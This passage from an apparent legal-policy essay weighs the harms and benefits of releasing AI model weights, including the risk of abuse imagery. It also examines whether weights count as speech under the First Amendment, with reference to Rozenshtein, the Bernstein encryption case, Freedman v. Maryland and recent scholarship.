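These numbers make a ban on the unfiltered version easy to defend. Many people would also think it worth $23,400 to spare a child from appearing in abuse videos, so the numbers don't rule out withholding even the filtered model for a time. They do show that anyone proposing a complete ban should give a separate justification for withholding the filtered model, rather than rely on the average of the two steps.

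Money is a poor measure of this harm. A person depicted in a sexual video may lose no money, so crime statistics based on financial losses can miss the harm. Economists sometimes ask how much people would pay to avoid a harm, but the answers depend on how much money people have, and children have almost none. A yearly total also leaves out later harm, since a video made this year can circulate for decades.

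Similar problems affect the benefits. In the Stanford study, people wanted $124.50 on average to go without chatbots for a month, but the median was $11.40, so a minority of keen users accounted for most of the total. Adding up such amounts treats an enthusiast's convenience and a child's safety as the same kind of thing. European judges would not have to treat them that way, because the Charter requires public bodies to make a child's best interests a primary consideration.

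### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, the main legal obstacle to a ban would be the First Amendment. If a law doesn't restrict speech, the government usually needs only a rational reason for it. If a law restricts speech incidentally, for a purpose unrelated to the speech's content, courts apply intermediate scrutiny. The government's interest must be important, and the law must not burden speech more than necessary. If a law targets speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny. The government must show a compelling interest and use the narrowest means available, and it often loses.

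Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that publishing weights is generally not speech. Those who disagree often cite a case from the 1990s in which the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The ruling never became binding, because the court withdrew it for a rehearing and the government then settled, but other courts adopted much of its reasoning.

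Rozenshtein accepts that source code can be speech but thinks weights are different. A programmer can read source code, while even an expert can't read a list of billions of numbers and say what it means. People use weights mainly to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech.

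Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The first is that a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, just as the government couldn't ban a video game on the ground that its machine code is unreadable. He thinks this would rarely matter, because most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2024, because open models are much more popular, and it doesn't help someone who needs a private or modified copy. The second exception is when someone publishes weights to make a point, for example to protest AI regulation. Courts would then apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government could still win.

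Other lawyers disagree about how far the First Amendment reaches. Paradis (2024) thinks laws aimed at language models raise "significant, even urgent" free speech questions. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects what models produce, because people have a right to receive information whatever its source. He also thinks it protects a company's choices about training data and safeguards, as it protects an editor's choices. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), in *Intentionally Unintentional*, argue that a model has no intentions, so its output isn't speech and users have no speech right to receive it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* calls the free speech objection to California's SB 1047 "quite weak", although its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

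Courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, so Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building free speech protections into any licensing system for them. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, is a good model. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, must go to court to stop a film, and must carry the burden of proof there. A licensing system with similar rules would be more likely to survive if judges later decided that weights are speech.

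### How the form of harm changes the scrutiny

If weights count as speech, the level of scrutiny a ban faces depends partly on the government's reason for it. A government that withholds a model because it can break into power stations is concerned with what the model does, and can plausibly ask for intermediate scrutiny. Withholding a model because of the pictures or messages people make with it is a restriction based on content, which points towards strict scrutiny. American law therefore makes it somewhat easier to restrict weights for catastrophic risks than for most diffuse harms.

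Some catastrophic risks also involve content, such as a model's explanation of how to make a pathogen. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied demanding scrutiny to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, but upheld it because the interest in preventing terrorism was so strong and Congress had drawn the law narrowly.

For diffuse harms, the government can point out that the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud or sexual images of real children. But a ban on a general model would also stop a huge amount of lawful writing and image-making, so it would be hard to call the ban narrow. Even a law against a particular kind of tool can face the same objection. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology. In a post in Techdirt's *strict scrutiny* collection, Mike Masnick condemns such apps but considers the law far too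 broad and "pretty clearly unconstitutional".

A duty to remove all sexual material from training data is the milder measure that does best under the European test, but it could therefore face the harder test in America. It singles out lawful adult content and, on Barthold's view, overrides a developer's editorial choices. A duty to remove only photographs of real child abuse would be much safer legally, because nobody has a right to possess them. But it would do less to prevent abuse, since a model trained on lawful pornography and ordinary pictures of children may be able to combine the two.
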